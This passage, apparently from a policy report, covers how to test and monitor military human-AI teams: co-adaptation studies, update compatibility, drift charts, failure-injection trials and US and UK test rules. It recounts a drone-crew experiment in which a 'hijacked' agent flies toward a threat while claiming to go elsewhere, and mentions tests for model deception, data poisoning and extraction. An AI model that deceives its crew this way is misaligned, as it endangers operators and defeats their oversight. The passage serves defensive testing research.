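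An earlier review seems to contradict them. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, report two-way adaptation in 84% of the papers they reviewed. But they searched for terms such as "co-learning" and selected papers that focused on two-way learning, so the high share mostly reflects the selection. Many of the experiments they list are small, some with ten or fewer participants. They also found that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" inconsistently, sometimes for a machine that adapts to people who don't change. A tester should therefore check whether the people, the machine or both changed in a study before applying its findings to a crew.

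In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams that worked with an AI teammate in weekly sessions over five weeks. The AI challenged quick agreement in nine teams and encouraged quiet members to contribute in the other eight. Students adjusted their language to the AI's role in the first session, but their ratings of its helpfulness changed from week to week with its behaviour. Teams with the encouraging version rated their collaboration lower than the others at first but higher by the end, so a single-session trial would have made the challenging version look better.

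The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the immediate change in language. It comes from students' ratings of their own teamwork on three questions, and their answers were not closely consistent across those questions. Nixon and colleagues also revised the AI teammate for both groups after the first session, which may have helped the encouraging version more. The teammate didn't remember individual students from week to week, so the students did most of the adapting.

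### Military proposals for learning together

Military researchers have begun to treat mutual learning as a design goal. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposes a model in which six quantities change over time: the human's expertise, trust and mental workload; the machine's competence and authority to act; and their shared awareness of the situation. In the model, good explanations from the machine help both sides learn faster, and uncertainty about the environment is supposed to reduce the machine's authority.

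They tried the model on a simulated legal assessment of whether the expected civilian harm from a strike would be excessive compared with its military advantage. In the scenario, planners intend to disable air defences around a coastal city by a cyberattack that might also disrupt hospitals. The machine's authority changes at the rate

0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ,

where T is trust, S is shared awareness and σ is uncertainty. Trust and awareness rose at first, but trust later collapsed and the machine's authority fell abruptly. The balance between advantage and harm was favourable for only 44% of the period, so the planners would have had to delay, change or abandon the strike.

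Maathuis and Cools take this as a sign that the model works, because it withdraws authority under uncertainty as doctrine requires. But with the scenario's starting values (T = 0.40, S = 0.25, σ = 0.35), authority rises at a rate of 0.18, and even if uncertainty jumped to 1, authority would still rise at about 0.02 until trust or awareness fell. Withdrawal therefore depends mostly on the operator losing trust. Because trust lags behind accuracy, a failing aid could keep its authority for a long time. A safer rule would reduce authority whenever uncertainty passes a limit, regardless of the operator's trust.

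The workload equation also seems to have the wrong sign. As printed, the human's workload falls faster when she does more of the work by hand, although Maathuis and Cools intend delegation to reduce it. The model is still useful as a list of quantities to record during a trial, but its numbers come from chosen equations and starting values, not from observing soldiers.

Experiments with people show more modest results. In one by van den Bosch and colleagues, summarised by Maathuis and Cools, structured exercises helped people understand the search-and-rescue robot they worked with, but this did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Testers who measured only how well operators could explain the machine would have overestimated the benefit of the exercises.

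### The case for letting them adapt

Forbidding adaptation would also cause problems. Without retraining, Maven's models would have kept failing in the snow of Ukraine. Operators need to adapt too, because an analyst who never learned where the machine is weak would waste time checking its easiest detections.

A machine can also adapt to one person quickly. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* tested a robot that assists wrist movements by continually estimating how each person controls them. For a typical participant, the estimate settled within about 20 seconds, and coordination improved over successive trials across the 20 people tested. Operators of military machines also differ, so a single setting will suit some of them badly. But a robot assisting a wrist gets immediate feedback from the movement, while an aid that recommends targets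 rarely gets feedback so soon.

The risk depends on the kind of adaptation. The wrist robot and NestRL adjust to a person within seconds or minutes while the underlying model stays the same, so their errors have little chance to build up over months. Retraining on operators' decisions changes the model for everyone, including units whose operators had no part in those decisions. A force could reasonably let a machine adjust to its operator during a mission but test every retrained model as a new version.

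Even quick personal adjustment can cause trouble when operators change places. A relief operator who takes over an aid mid-mission may inherit settings that suit her predecessor, and her own habits may come from a different machine. Overcooked agents that had trained separately failed when paired, which shows how badly two competent partners can work together, though people can talk to each other and those agents could not. A unit can look for the problem by swapping operators between machines during a trial, before casualties or a change of shift force a swap.

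## Testing and monitoring a pair that has learned together

If a pair does badly after operators trade machines, the cause could be the operator, the machine or the match between them. Testers can tell which it is by changing one thing at a time.

1. Freeze the machine. The developers stop all learning, including any settings the aid adjusts to its operator, and save a copy. Later changes in the pair's score must then come from the operator or the conditions. Running the frozen copy alone on the cases from its first test shows how far the machine itself has changed.
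2. Pair the frozen machine with a new operator of similar skill. A drop in the score suggests that the machine works well only with its usual operator's habits.
3. Pair the original operator with another copy of the machine. A drop here suggests that her habits suit only her own machine.
4. Reunite the original pair on the task they first passed. A score below their first result shows that adapting to recent work has cost them some of their earlier ability. A score below their result just before the swaps suggests that the trial itself tired or unsettled the operator.
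5. Change the conditions, for example by jamming a sensor, and repeat the comparison. This shows whether the pair's shared habits still help when the data are bad.

The third step, swapping copies, tests nothing if every unit has an identical model and the aid keeps no personal settings. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes how copies of a medical system can diverge when two hospitals update them separately, so that a doctor who enters the same facts at both gets different diagnoses. The paper also distinguishes systems that developers update in separate steps from those that learn continuously. A continuously learning system has no fixed version to test unless someone saves one.

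### A crossed comparison

Suppose operator A normally works with machine 1 and operator B with machine 2. Testers compare the average score of the home pairs (A1 and B2) with the average score of the swapped pairs (A2 and B1). Each average includes both operators and both machines once, so a talented operator or a better machine raises both averages equally. The difference between them reflects how well the partners match. The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

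| | Clear conditions | Jamming |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs, before learning together | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Swapped pairs | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Home pairs | 0.90 | 0.75 |

In clear conditions, learning together raised the score by 0.30. A gain of 0.10 remained after a swap, so that part probably comes from general skill with this kind of machine. The other 0.20 is specific to the pair. Under jamming, the general gain was still 0.10, but the pair-specific gain fell by half to 0.10.

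Home pairs score 10 percentage points higher than swapped pairs under jamming, which is a good reason to keep them together. A tester who looked only at the losses might conclude that swapped pairs are more robust, because they lose only 5 points to jamming while home pairs lose 15. The commander should still plan for 0.65, the swapped pairs' score under jamming, because a casualty could force a swap while the enemy is jamming. If operators alone score 0.70 under jamming, home pairs should keep using the aid and swapped pairs should work without it.

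Operators who know they have a different machine may check it more carefully. Testers can reduce this effect by telling all operators that their machine may change, then giving some of them their own machine back. Each pairing also needs new cases of similar difficulty. If there are only a few pairs, testers should report confidence bounds on the averages. A swapped pair's score may improve quickly after the first test, so testers should keep the pair together and record how long its score takes to recover.

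### A partner switch between machines

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, measured recovery time in a machine-only version of this test. CooT is an agent that plays the cooking game Overcooked. Its underlying model stays fixed, but it adapts to a partner by using their last five episodes together as part of its input. After CooT had played with one simulated partner, the researchers suddenly swapped in another. One partner tended to keep moving, one tended to stand still, and one avoided picking up dishes.

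Across six partner switches, CooT took between one and six episodes, averaging 3.67, to regain the score it normally reached with the new partner. Recovery took six episodes after a switch from the active partner to the dish-averse one and two after the reverse, so testers should swap in both directions.

These results are encouraging for machines with a short memory. After five episodes, CooT's input no longer contains anything about the old partner, so the slowest recoveries may reflect only the time that information takes to drop out. An operator can't clear months of habit this way. The standard for recovery was also modest, since in this kitchen CooT averaged only 47% of the score achieved by an agent trained for each partner.

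Simulated partners can also mislead developers about which machine to choose. Wang and colleagues tested four agents in the same kitchen, first with simulated partners and then with 36 people, who each played eight rounds with every agent.

| Agent | Average score with simulated partners | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP, trained with partners that have varied preferences | 41.1 | 40.5 |
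| MEP, trained with partners that behave in varied ways | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| BC, trained to imitate recorded play | 26.2 | 51.0 |

HSP scored highest with simulated partners and lowest with people. The top three scores with simulated partners are too close to rank reliably, but they gave no sign that HSP would do so much worse than CooT with people. The results probably differ because each simulated partner kept the same preferences whatever the agent did, while people noticed what the agent was doing and adjusted. For the same reason, the partner-switch experiment tests only the machine's side of mutual adaptation. No experiment in the study switched a person between machines and timed the recovery.

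### Updates that break an operator's habits

An update can have the same effect as a swap, because it gives every operator a machine that she hasn't learned to work with. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed measuring how much an update preserves. Their compatibility score is

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right).

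Suppose the old model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases, the new one on 850, and both on 740. Compatibility is 740/800 = 0.925. The new model corrects 110 of the old errors but makes 60 new ones, all in cases where operators had learned to trust the old model.

Suppose the operators have learned exactly where the old model fails. They accept its answer in the other 800 cases and judge the 200 difficult ones themselves, getting 80% of those right. The team is then right in 800 + 160 = 960 cases. If the operators keep the same habits after the update, they accept those 60 errors, and the team is right in only 740 + 160 = 900 cases. Its accuracy falls from 96% to 90%, although the model's rises from 80% to 85%. Once the operators have learned where the new model fails, the team is right in 850 + 0.8 × 150 = 970 cases.

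An operator who accepted everything would have improved from 80% to 85%. An incompatible update therefore most harms the operators who best know the machine's weaknesses.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with online workers, who decided whether objects were defective with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could instead have the answer computed perfectly, for no reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers earned more if the update introduced no new errors. If it did introduce some, they did worse than they would have without the update, though their performance later stabilised.

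The experiment is good evidence that a better machine can make a team perform worse. But Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, and workers learned the result after every object. Targeting crews would probably take longer to learn an updated model's weaknesses, and might never have known the old model's so precisely.

Ordinary retraining doesn't ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The second models were always more accurate, but average compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Few real updates use 25 times as much data, so routine ones may score higher. Developers can also train for compatibility by minimising

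L + λD,

where L is the usual penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old model got right, and λ sets how much the extra penalty counts. In these tests, developers could gain some compatibility at little cost in accuracy, but high compatibility could make the new model less accurate.

The score treats all new errors alike, although an error does less harm in a case the operator would have checked anyway. A unit should therefore also calculate compatibility for just the cases where its operators usually accept the system's advice without checking. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) goes further and tailors updates to individual users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy far more for some users than for others. In a military unit, it might make each update easier but swaps harder, because every operator would have a different model.

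Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that updates turned many right answers into wrong ones, especially when the new model was only slightly better overall. Adding a component trained for compatibility reduced these new errors by about 40% in one update, from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested signals that might predict new errors as they occur, across five updates of small language models. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions. On harder maths and code, it often helped to compare the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the same answer. No signal worked best everywhere, and the coding tests contained few new errors to learn from. Most of the signals also require access to a model's internal workings, which commercial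 suppliers often withhold.

### Helping a crew judge an update

Crews can't easily tell whether an update has made a machine worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent in a simple grid game, and most groups then decided whether to adopt its updated version. Some people saw both versions replay the situation in which they had given the correction. Others saw both versions in a situation chosen to make their scores differ as much as possible. When an update made the agent worse overall, 42.0% of judgements were correct among people who saw the replay, compared with 72.7% among those who saw the chosen situation.

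The replay group was still just as satisfied with what it had seen, so asking crews whether a briefing on an update was helpful would not reveal the problem. Developers who retrain a model to recognise tanks in snow should show crews not only the snow images that prompted the update but also cases where the old and new models disagree, including ones the old model got right. Experts first have to establish the right answers to these cases, since the researchers needed to score both versions to choose their contrasts.

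Operators may not notice an update from the machine's explanations either. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) found that changes in an AI's explanations after an update could affect people's trust and satisfaction but not their tendency to adopt its advice. A unit that monitored only trust might therefore record a change when reliance had stayed the same.

### Monitoring in service

A pair that passes all these tests can still drift afterwards. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a presentation by the Pentagon's digital and AI office, warns that testing "cannot stop at deployment" and advises testers to save some data for future use. A unit can also track errors with a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small signs of trouble until they are unlikely to be chance:

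S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t reaches h.

Here x_t is 1 if the team's decision in check t was wrong and 0 if it was right, and S starts at zero. The allowance k lies between the error rate the unit accepts and the higher rate it wants to detect. Each error raises S by 1 − k, and each right decision lowers it by k, but never below zero.

Suppose the team's error rate rises from 5% to 12%, with k = 0.08 and h = 3. At 5%, S falls by an average of 0.03 per check and so stays near zero. At 12%, it rises by an average of 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 per check and reaches the alarm after around 60 independently checked decisions on average. This is fewer than the 3/0.04 = 75 that the average rise alone would suggest, because S can't fall below zero. The alarm sounds after 4 errors in 12 consecutive checks, 5 in 25, 6 in 37 and so on.

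People usually choose h and k by calculating the average run length, which the statistics software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. The run length should be long while the error rate is acceptable and short after the rate rises. With the settings above, a team whose error rate stayed at 5% would have a false alarm about once every 650 to 700 checks. Lowering h to 2 would cut the simple estimate of the detection time from 75 checks to 50, but increase false alarms to about one every 200 checks.

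After an update, when trouble is more likely, a unit can start S above zero. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) calls this a head start. Starting at 1.5 would halve the estimate to about 38 checks but cause more false alarms early on.

A unit that makes 200 decisions a day and independently checks 5% of them completes ten checks a day, so a delay of 75 checks lasts seven and a half days of operation. In that time it makes 1,500 decisions and about 180 errors, compared with 75 at the old error rate. Checking 20% of decisions would cut the delay to less than two days.

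### When nobody knows the right answer

*TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional methods of detecting drift assume a continuous stream of correct answers to compare against. A targeting cell rarely has one. If strike assessments take ten days, the alarm in this example is delayed by another ten days. A chart based only on strikes would also miss a growing tendency to reject real launchers.

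A faster check is to have experts judge a random sample without seeing the machine's answers, but experts make mistakes too. If there are two possible answers and the checkers are wrong 3% of the time, a true error rate of 5% appears as 0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.7%. That is close enough to k = 0.08 that false alarms would be frequent. The unit should therefore set k from the error rate its own checkers measured when the team was known to be working well.

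Some measures can be tracked without knowing the right answers, such as how often operators override the machine, how long they spend on each case, or how much new images differ from the training data. A change in these is only a reason to investigate. Fewer overrides, for example, may mean that the machine has improved or that operators have stopped checking it.

Planted cases avoid the delay and help separate drift from changing conditions. Fog raises the error rate on ordinary cases even if the pair hasn't changed, but the pair's score on planted cases of constant difficulty should stay the same from month to month. A unit with enough checks can also keep separate charts for clear and bad weather.

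### Tracing drift to its source

Even a correct alarm doesn't show where the drift began. TRACE is a benchmark that tests whether software can find the starting point from a system's log. Zuniga and colleagues took recorded demonstrations of household tasks and inserted one fault into each, producing 1,918 altered records. An object might move unexpectedly, a sensor might misidentify it, the AI might repeat an action in a loop, a new rule might block a step, or a scripted human might take over.

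Each record lists what happened at every step. Its labels give the type of fault, when it began, who was responsible, the mechanism that caused it and the part of the system affected, such as the state of the world or the machine's observations. Three reviewers checked a sample and confirmed 98.1% of the labels they judged.

The first results were misleadingly good because one field in the log recorded changes made by the software that inserted the faults, which revealed the answer to the model. The model's estimate of when a fault began was wrong by an average of 0.06 steps with that field and 8.4 steps without it. Testers who plant faults in a military trial should check for similar clues, such as an unusual file name or timestamp.

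Zuniga and colleagues then compared several models without the revealing field. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the possible answers, where 1 is best. The best model overall, a neural network that reads the steps in order, scored 0.76 for identifying the affected part of the system, 0.87 for who was responsible and 0.51 for the mechanism. A much simpler statistical model scored 0.70, 0.86 and 0.49. A network similar to the best model gave the best estimates of when the fault began, which were off by about four steps on average and within one step in 52% of cases.

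These results are well above chance, and software of this kind can work without being given the right answers once it has been trained on labelled examples. But many of the errors came from confusing a change in the world with a faulty observation of it. A targeting unit would need to tell these apart, because it would have to create a new database record if a building had changed use, but work on the sensor or model if an image had been misread.

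TRACE also bears little resemblance to mutual adaptation. Its faults are sudden and occur within a single task, while a crew and its aid may drift over months. The human takeovers follow a script, and no person in the records gradually stops checking the machine. Zuniga and colleagues acknowledge that real drift is more mixed and gradual than the drift in their benchmark, that nobody has tested the method outside household tasks, and that good scores may not predict whether real operators could diagnose a fault. For now, the benchmark is better suited to developing diagnostic software than to approving it for use by a unit.

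### What to do after an alarm

To narrow down the cause of an alarm, a unit can first run the current machine and the frozen copy on the same saved cases. If the current machine does worse, it has changed. If both do equally well, the unit shows the operators planted cases with fixed advice. A lower catch rate than before suggests that the operators have changed, while an unchanged rate suggests that the conditions have.

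Rolling back to an older model makes sense when an update has caused the trouble and the crew has hardly used it. The rollback becomes riskier the longer the crew works with the update. In the compatibility example, the new model is right on 850 cases and the old one is right on 740 of those, so the rollback's compatibility is only 740/850 = 0.87. For a crew that has fully adapted to the new model, the rollback would introduce 110 new errors, compared with 60 from the original update. If the unit suspects corrupted training data, it also has to choose a version from before the corruption. Sheng and Lu tried using the old model only for questions on which the new one seems likely to have become worse, but they present this only as a proof of concept.

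Freezing the machine's learning is a sensible first response while the cause is unclear. It keeps bad labels out of the next version and gives investigators a fixed system to examine. But it leaves any existing fault in place, does not stop the operators from changing, and prevents the machine from learning about new terrain or equipment.

The unit should retrain the crew if the machine still works well but the operators have stopped checking it, or if they are still using habits suited to an older version. The training should include cases the machine gets wrong, especially ones the old version got right. The unit should then repeat the planted cases to see whether the catch rate has recovered.

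Withdrawing the aid is justified when the team does worse with it than operators do alone, or when the unit suspects an attack it can't contain. The unit can limit the withdrawal to the conditions that cause the problem, such as jamming. Without the aid, operators usually handle fewer cases, and those who rarely work unaided may have lost some of the skill they need. The unit should therefore set the withdrawal threshold in advance and regularly practise working without the aid.

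## Full-team trials and the decision to field

Practice without the aid prepares a crew for its planned removal, but in combat the aid may fail mid-task without warning. Failure injection means deliberately causing a fault during a trial to see whether the team notices and recovers. The whole team has to take part, because the person who sees the first sign of a fault may not be able to do anything about it.

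### Injecting failures into a drone crew

Researchers at Arizona State University have used this method in a simulator where three teammates fly a drone past a series of targets and photograph them. A navigator sends the flight plan, a pilot controls altitude and speed, and a photographer adjusts the camera and tells the others whether each picture is good enough. The teammates communicate only by text message, so the researchers have the exact time of every message. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) summarises three of the researchers' experiments.

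In the first experiment, the pilot was always another student, but the researchers told the other two members in 10 of the 20 teams that the pilot was a computer. Those teams planned less and photographed their targets less efficiently. Beliefs about a machine can therefore change a team's performance even if the machine stays the same, so testers should brief participants exactly as the unit will brief its operators.

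The second experiment compared three kinds of pilot, with ten teams each: real software, a student, and a trained experimenter who followed a script for asking the right questions at the right time. The experimenter's teams performed best and overcame the most unexpected problems, while the other two groups performed as well as each other. The experimenter was much more practised than the students, so the script may explain only part of the advantage.

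In the third experiment, a trained experimenter in another room posed as a software pilot with a limited vocabulary. Each team had two students, who flew ten 40-minute missions with this pilot in two sessions a week or two apart. The first mission was a baseline without failures. In the other nine, the researchers introduced failures at chosen targets, and the team had a limited time to overcome each failure.

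| Failure | What the researchers did | How the teams coped |
|---|---|---|
| Display failure | Removed or corrupted information on the pilot's or photographer's screen | Overcame more as the missions went on |
| Agent failure | Had the pilot misunderstand teammates, fail to anticipate their needs or give them wrong information | Overcame fewer as the missions went on |
| Hijacked agent | Had the pilot fly to a known threat while claiming to be going elsewhere | Did worse than with the other two |

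The 2019 summary counts 20 teams, while *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) counts 22. Neither gives the percentage of failures that the teams overcame, so the results support a ranking of the failures but not a recovery rate.

The decline with agent failures is the most worrying result, because practice should have helped. Demir and colleagues suggest that a teammate's odd behaviour takes longer to recognise than a blank display, which is obvious to at least one person. They also suggest the students trusted the agent too much and themselves too little, so they let the failure continue. The ranking is less certain than it looks, though, because harder failures had different time limits.

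The poor results against the hijacking are also hard to interpret because each team faced it once, near the end of the last mission, which had 20 targets instead of the usual 11 to 13. The students were busy, probably tired, and facing something they had never seen. A better design would hijack the agent in a different mission for each team, so that testers could separate the difficulty of the attack from its timing.

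### Communication during a failure

To measure how regular a team's communication was, the researchers recorded who had sent a message in each minute, then looked for pairs of minutes in which everyone had done the same thing. Determinism is the share of these matches that belong to a longer repeated sequence:

determinism = matches within repeated sequences / all matches.

The measure is 0% if no sequence repeats and 100% if the pattern repeats perfectly. In the second experiment, communication was rigid in teams with the software pilot and erratic in teams with a student pilot. The experimenter's teams fell between the two and performed best. The researchers report that moderately stable communication was also associated with recovery from all three kinds of failure in the third experiment.

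The published evidence for that last finding is thin. The summary illustrates it with two teams, a successful one with 48% determinism and an unsuccessful one with 54%. It also calls the successful team more rigid, although by its own definition a lower score means less rigidity. Silence can also raise the score. In the software team shown from the second experiment, high determinism tended to come from periods when nobody sent anything.

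Testers would therefore do better to look at which team members communicate during failures than to aim for a particular score. The successful team overcame every failure, including the hijacking, and all its members sent more messages during each one. In the other team, the navigator took no part in dealing with the agent failure.

### Measuring recovery

Demir and colleagues split recovery into the time a team takes to work out a new way of doing the task and the time it takes to carry it out, each as a share of the 2,400-second mission. A team that spent three minutes deciding what to do and two minutes doing it would score 0.075 and 0.05. The split is useful because better training or warnings might shorten the time spent deciding, while the time spent carrying out the plan may depend on the controls.

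Later measures use data from the whole system. Grimm (2020), in *Dynamical Analysis and Modeling of Team Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, tracked the aircraft, the operators' controls and the messages, and used entropy (a measure of unpredictability) to detect when a team was reorganising itself. Teams that reached the peak of this reorganisation sooner photographed targets more efficiently, but slower teams scored higher on a separate measure of performance during and after a failure. Unless lower scores on that measure were better, the two results conflict on whether reaching the peak sooner helps.

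*Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, a later analysis of two such experiments, found that the new measures correlated less consistently with the overall mission score and with whether the team overcame the failure. Those two outcomes matter most to commanders, so the new measures can't yet replace them.

The second of these experiments, with 30 teams, also tested training. Teams that had practised passing on information at the right time overcame more agent failures. Students trained on the agent's weaknesses had steadier trust in it, but their teams performed no better than the control group. A training course that improves answers on a trust questionnaire may therefore not help teams recover from agent failures.

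Student teams are useful for developing a trial because researchers can repeat the same failure many times at little cost. But like the students in the trivia study, they can't show how well a military crew would recover. Team members were about 23 on average, earned $10 an hour and faced no danger. In a serving crew, a junior operator may hesitate to contradict a superior who believes the machine. The agent in the third experiment was a person following a plan, and real software may fail in ways the plan didn't include.

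### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose teams recover from the injected fault in all of n independent trials. If the true rate of failing to recover were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Supporting the claim that teams fail to recover in less than 1% of cases takes 300 trials without a failure. Even if all 20 Arizona teams had overcome the hijacking, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 14%.

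Missions flown by the same team are not independent, because a team that handles one fault well will probably handle the next one well too. If each team flies m missions and the correlation between the results of one team's missions is ρ, the number of trials has to be divided by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 30 teams, ten missions each and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 300 missions are then equivalent to about 107 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 2.8%.

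Flying more missions with the same teams soon adds little information. Thirty teams can't provide more information than 30/0.2 = 150 independent trials, however many missions they fly, so the bound can't fall below 2%. Testers would need 84 teams flying ten missions each to lower it to 1%. They can't estimate ρ from a trial without failures, so they have to use earlier trials in which some teams failed.

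A single failure raises the upper bound substantially, to about 4.7/n. With one failure, 300 independent trials support a claim of "under 1.6%", and a claim of "under 1%" requires about 475. To compare two versions of the aid, testers need about 80 independent trials with each to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the recovery rate from 60% to 80%.

These bounds apply only to the conditions and the model version tested. If developers update the model after 150 of 300 clean trials, only the last 150 test the version the unit will receive, and the bound doubles to 2%. The bound is on the rate at which teams fail to recover once a fault has occurred, so the share of all missions lost is smaller when faults are rare. If the fault occurs on one mission in 50 and teams fail to recover 2.8% of the time, they would lose about one mission in 1,800 to it. That rate could be much higher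 if an enemy can cause the fault at will.

### What simulation can add

Few armed forces can spare 84 crews for one trial, so testers must rely partly on simulation. In live trials, real people use real equipment. In virtual trials, real people use simulated equipment, and in constructive trials, software simulates both. Constructive trials can cover thousands of combinations of weather and faults, which helps testers choose which ones to try with people. Virtual trials let a real crew deal with a hijacked aircraft without endangering anyone.

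Simulated operators only follow their scripts, however, so the number of real crews still limits what testers can claim about people.

Before testers use a simulation as evidence, they have to verify it (check that it works as its designers intended) and validate it (check that it matches reality closely enough for the purpose). An official then accredits it for that purpose. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, calls for continuous validation, with statistical comparisons between a simulation's predictions and the results of physical tests.

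Suppose a simulation predicts that crews will recover from a frozen display 90% of the time. If they recover in only 21 of 30 live trials, the simulation is probably wrong, because if the true rate were 90%, a result that bad would occur only about once in 500 sets of 30 trials. If they recover in 27 of the 30, the result matches the prediction, but it is also consistent with any true rate between about 73% and 98%. Agreement on a small number of live trials is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. Testers should write down the prediction before the trials and run them in the conditions where they most need the simulation to be right, such as the densest fog in which the unit expects to work.

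### The rules in late 2026

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the most detailed American rule on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires test agencies to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, including when it exceeds its expected limits, and whether they recognise and react to anything unexpected. Practice may lag behind the manual, since Singh and Szajnfarber complained in September 2025 that testing had focused on the machine and not on how it fits with its operators.

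The manual requires survivability tests to include attempts to deceive the model, poison its data and extract information from it. Testers must also keep a set of test data that the developers never see, with examples unlike the training data.

For systems that change, the test plan must state when and how often developers train the model, including during the test. The programme manager must set criteria in advance for retesting after fielding. Testers must also support ways to detect data drift and to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

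The manual has two large gaps. It lets each test agency define an adequate test, so one agency might run 30 trials and another 300. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature. Yet US Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven in the war with Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The manual also does not cover chatbots that analysts use to write intelligence reports, as in the case of the Chinese ship.

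The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental tests of AI-enabled systems also leaves generative AI to a future edition. Its advice to government test teams is not binding. It mainly recommends involving testers from the start, while they can still influence a system's design and the plan for using it, and studying calibrated trust and human-machine teaming early enough to avoid expensive rework. It also warns that frequent changes to a system make it hard to generalise from any one test.

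The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, offers a framework for testing how AI fits with its users. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (CDAO, 2024) describes the framework's purpose as evaluating whether a tool helps people understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. CDAO treats operational testing, which includes realistic adversaries, separately. Testers of a human-AI team need to combine the two, because an adversary may make the tool hard to use.

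All of these documents were still current in mid-2026. The Department of War's official index, *DoW Issuances*, listed the manual without amendments in July. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed the guidebook in June, and CDAO's website still offered the framework in July. But DOT&E announced in March that it would overhaul test policy and manuals, so testers should check for new versions before writing a plan.

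Britain's main rule is Joint Service Publication 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for their use of AI. This would address the Republican congressman Don Bacon's 2025 complaint that the Pentagon often has too little clarity about "who is responsible for what" (quoted in Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026).

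### From results to a release decision

An assurance argument connects test results, which aren't enough on their own, to the decision whether to give a unit an aid. It states a claim, the evidence for it and the conditions in which it holds. Jin (2025) proposes a claims-based framework of this kind for the Pentagon, intended to speed up fielding without overlooking critical risks.

For example, the claim that crews choose the right target more often with an aid than without it depends on two narrower claims: that the aid is accurate enough in the expected conditions, and that crews notice and recover when it isn't. Testing the aid on a thousand labelled images may support the first claim without providing any evidence about the second. Setting out the argument this way lets a critic challenge a particular step. But people who want to field a system can easily collect only favourable evidence,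 so somebody outside the programme should look for evidence against each claim.

The table turns some invented results into terms of release.

| Trial result | Term of release |
|---|---|
| With the aid, crews do better than unaided crews when visibility is above 800 metres and worse when it is below 500 | Limit of use: work without the aid below 800 metres until a new test covers the gap |
| Crews recover from a frozen display within two minutes, but only if they have a second video feed | Fallback: without a second feed, stop relying on the display and use the practised manual procedure |
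| Crews miss most plausible false summaries | Unresolved risk: no strike may depend on a summary alone, and a named commander accepts the remaining risk until a fixed date |
| All trials used one version of the model and images of desert | Retest triggers: any retraining, a new sensor or a move to another kind of terrain |

A limit is useful only if the crew can tell when they have reached it, which is why the example gives visibility in metres. Testers can check a limit by letting conditions cross it during a trial and recording whether the crew stops relying on the aid.

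The fallback needs its own test. The fail-safe on the drone boats that stopped off California worked as designed, but still left more than a dozen of them drifting. Fallbacks can also overload people. If a cell can handle 200 cases a day with an aid and 60 without it, the release should specify which 140 the staff may leave, or they will probably rush through all 200.

An unresolved risk should have an owner and an expiry date, because otherwise a temporary exception tends to become permanent. The owner should be someone who can stop the use of the aid. A programme manager who accepts the risk but is judged mainly on the delivery date has little reason to stop it.

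Sometimes the evidence supports only a partial release. A unit could use the aid to search for targets while analysts still check every image that matters, or use it only in exercises until enough crews have flown enough missions with it. Both options produce data for the next decision, but only about the limited use.

### Fielding quickly or testing fully

Since 2025, Pentagon leaders have favoured speed. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) launched seven "pace-setting projects" for AI. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying it out. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, each project has a single accountable leader and an aggressive timeline, and reports monthly to the deputy secretary.

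The department had already cut DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed or had poor operational tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his explanation that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems.

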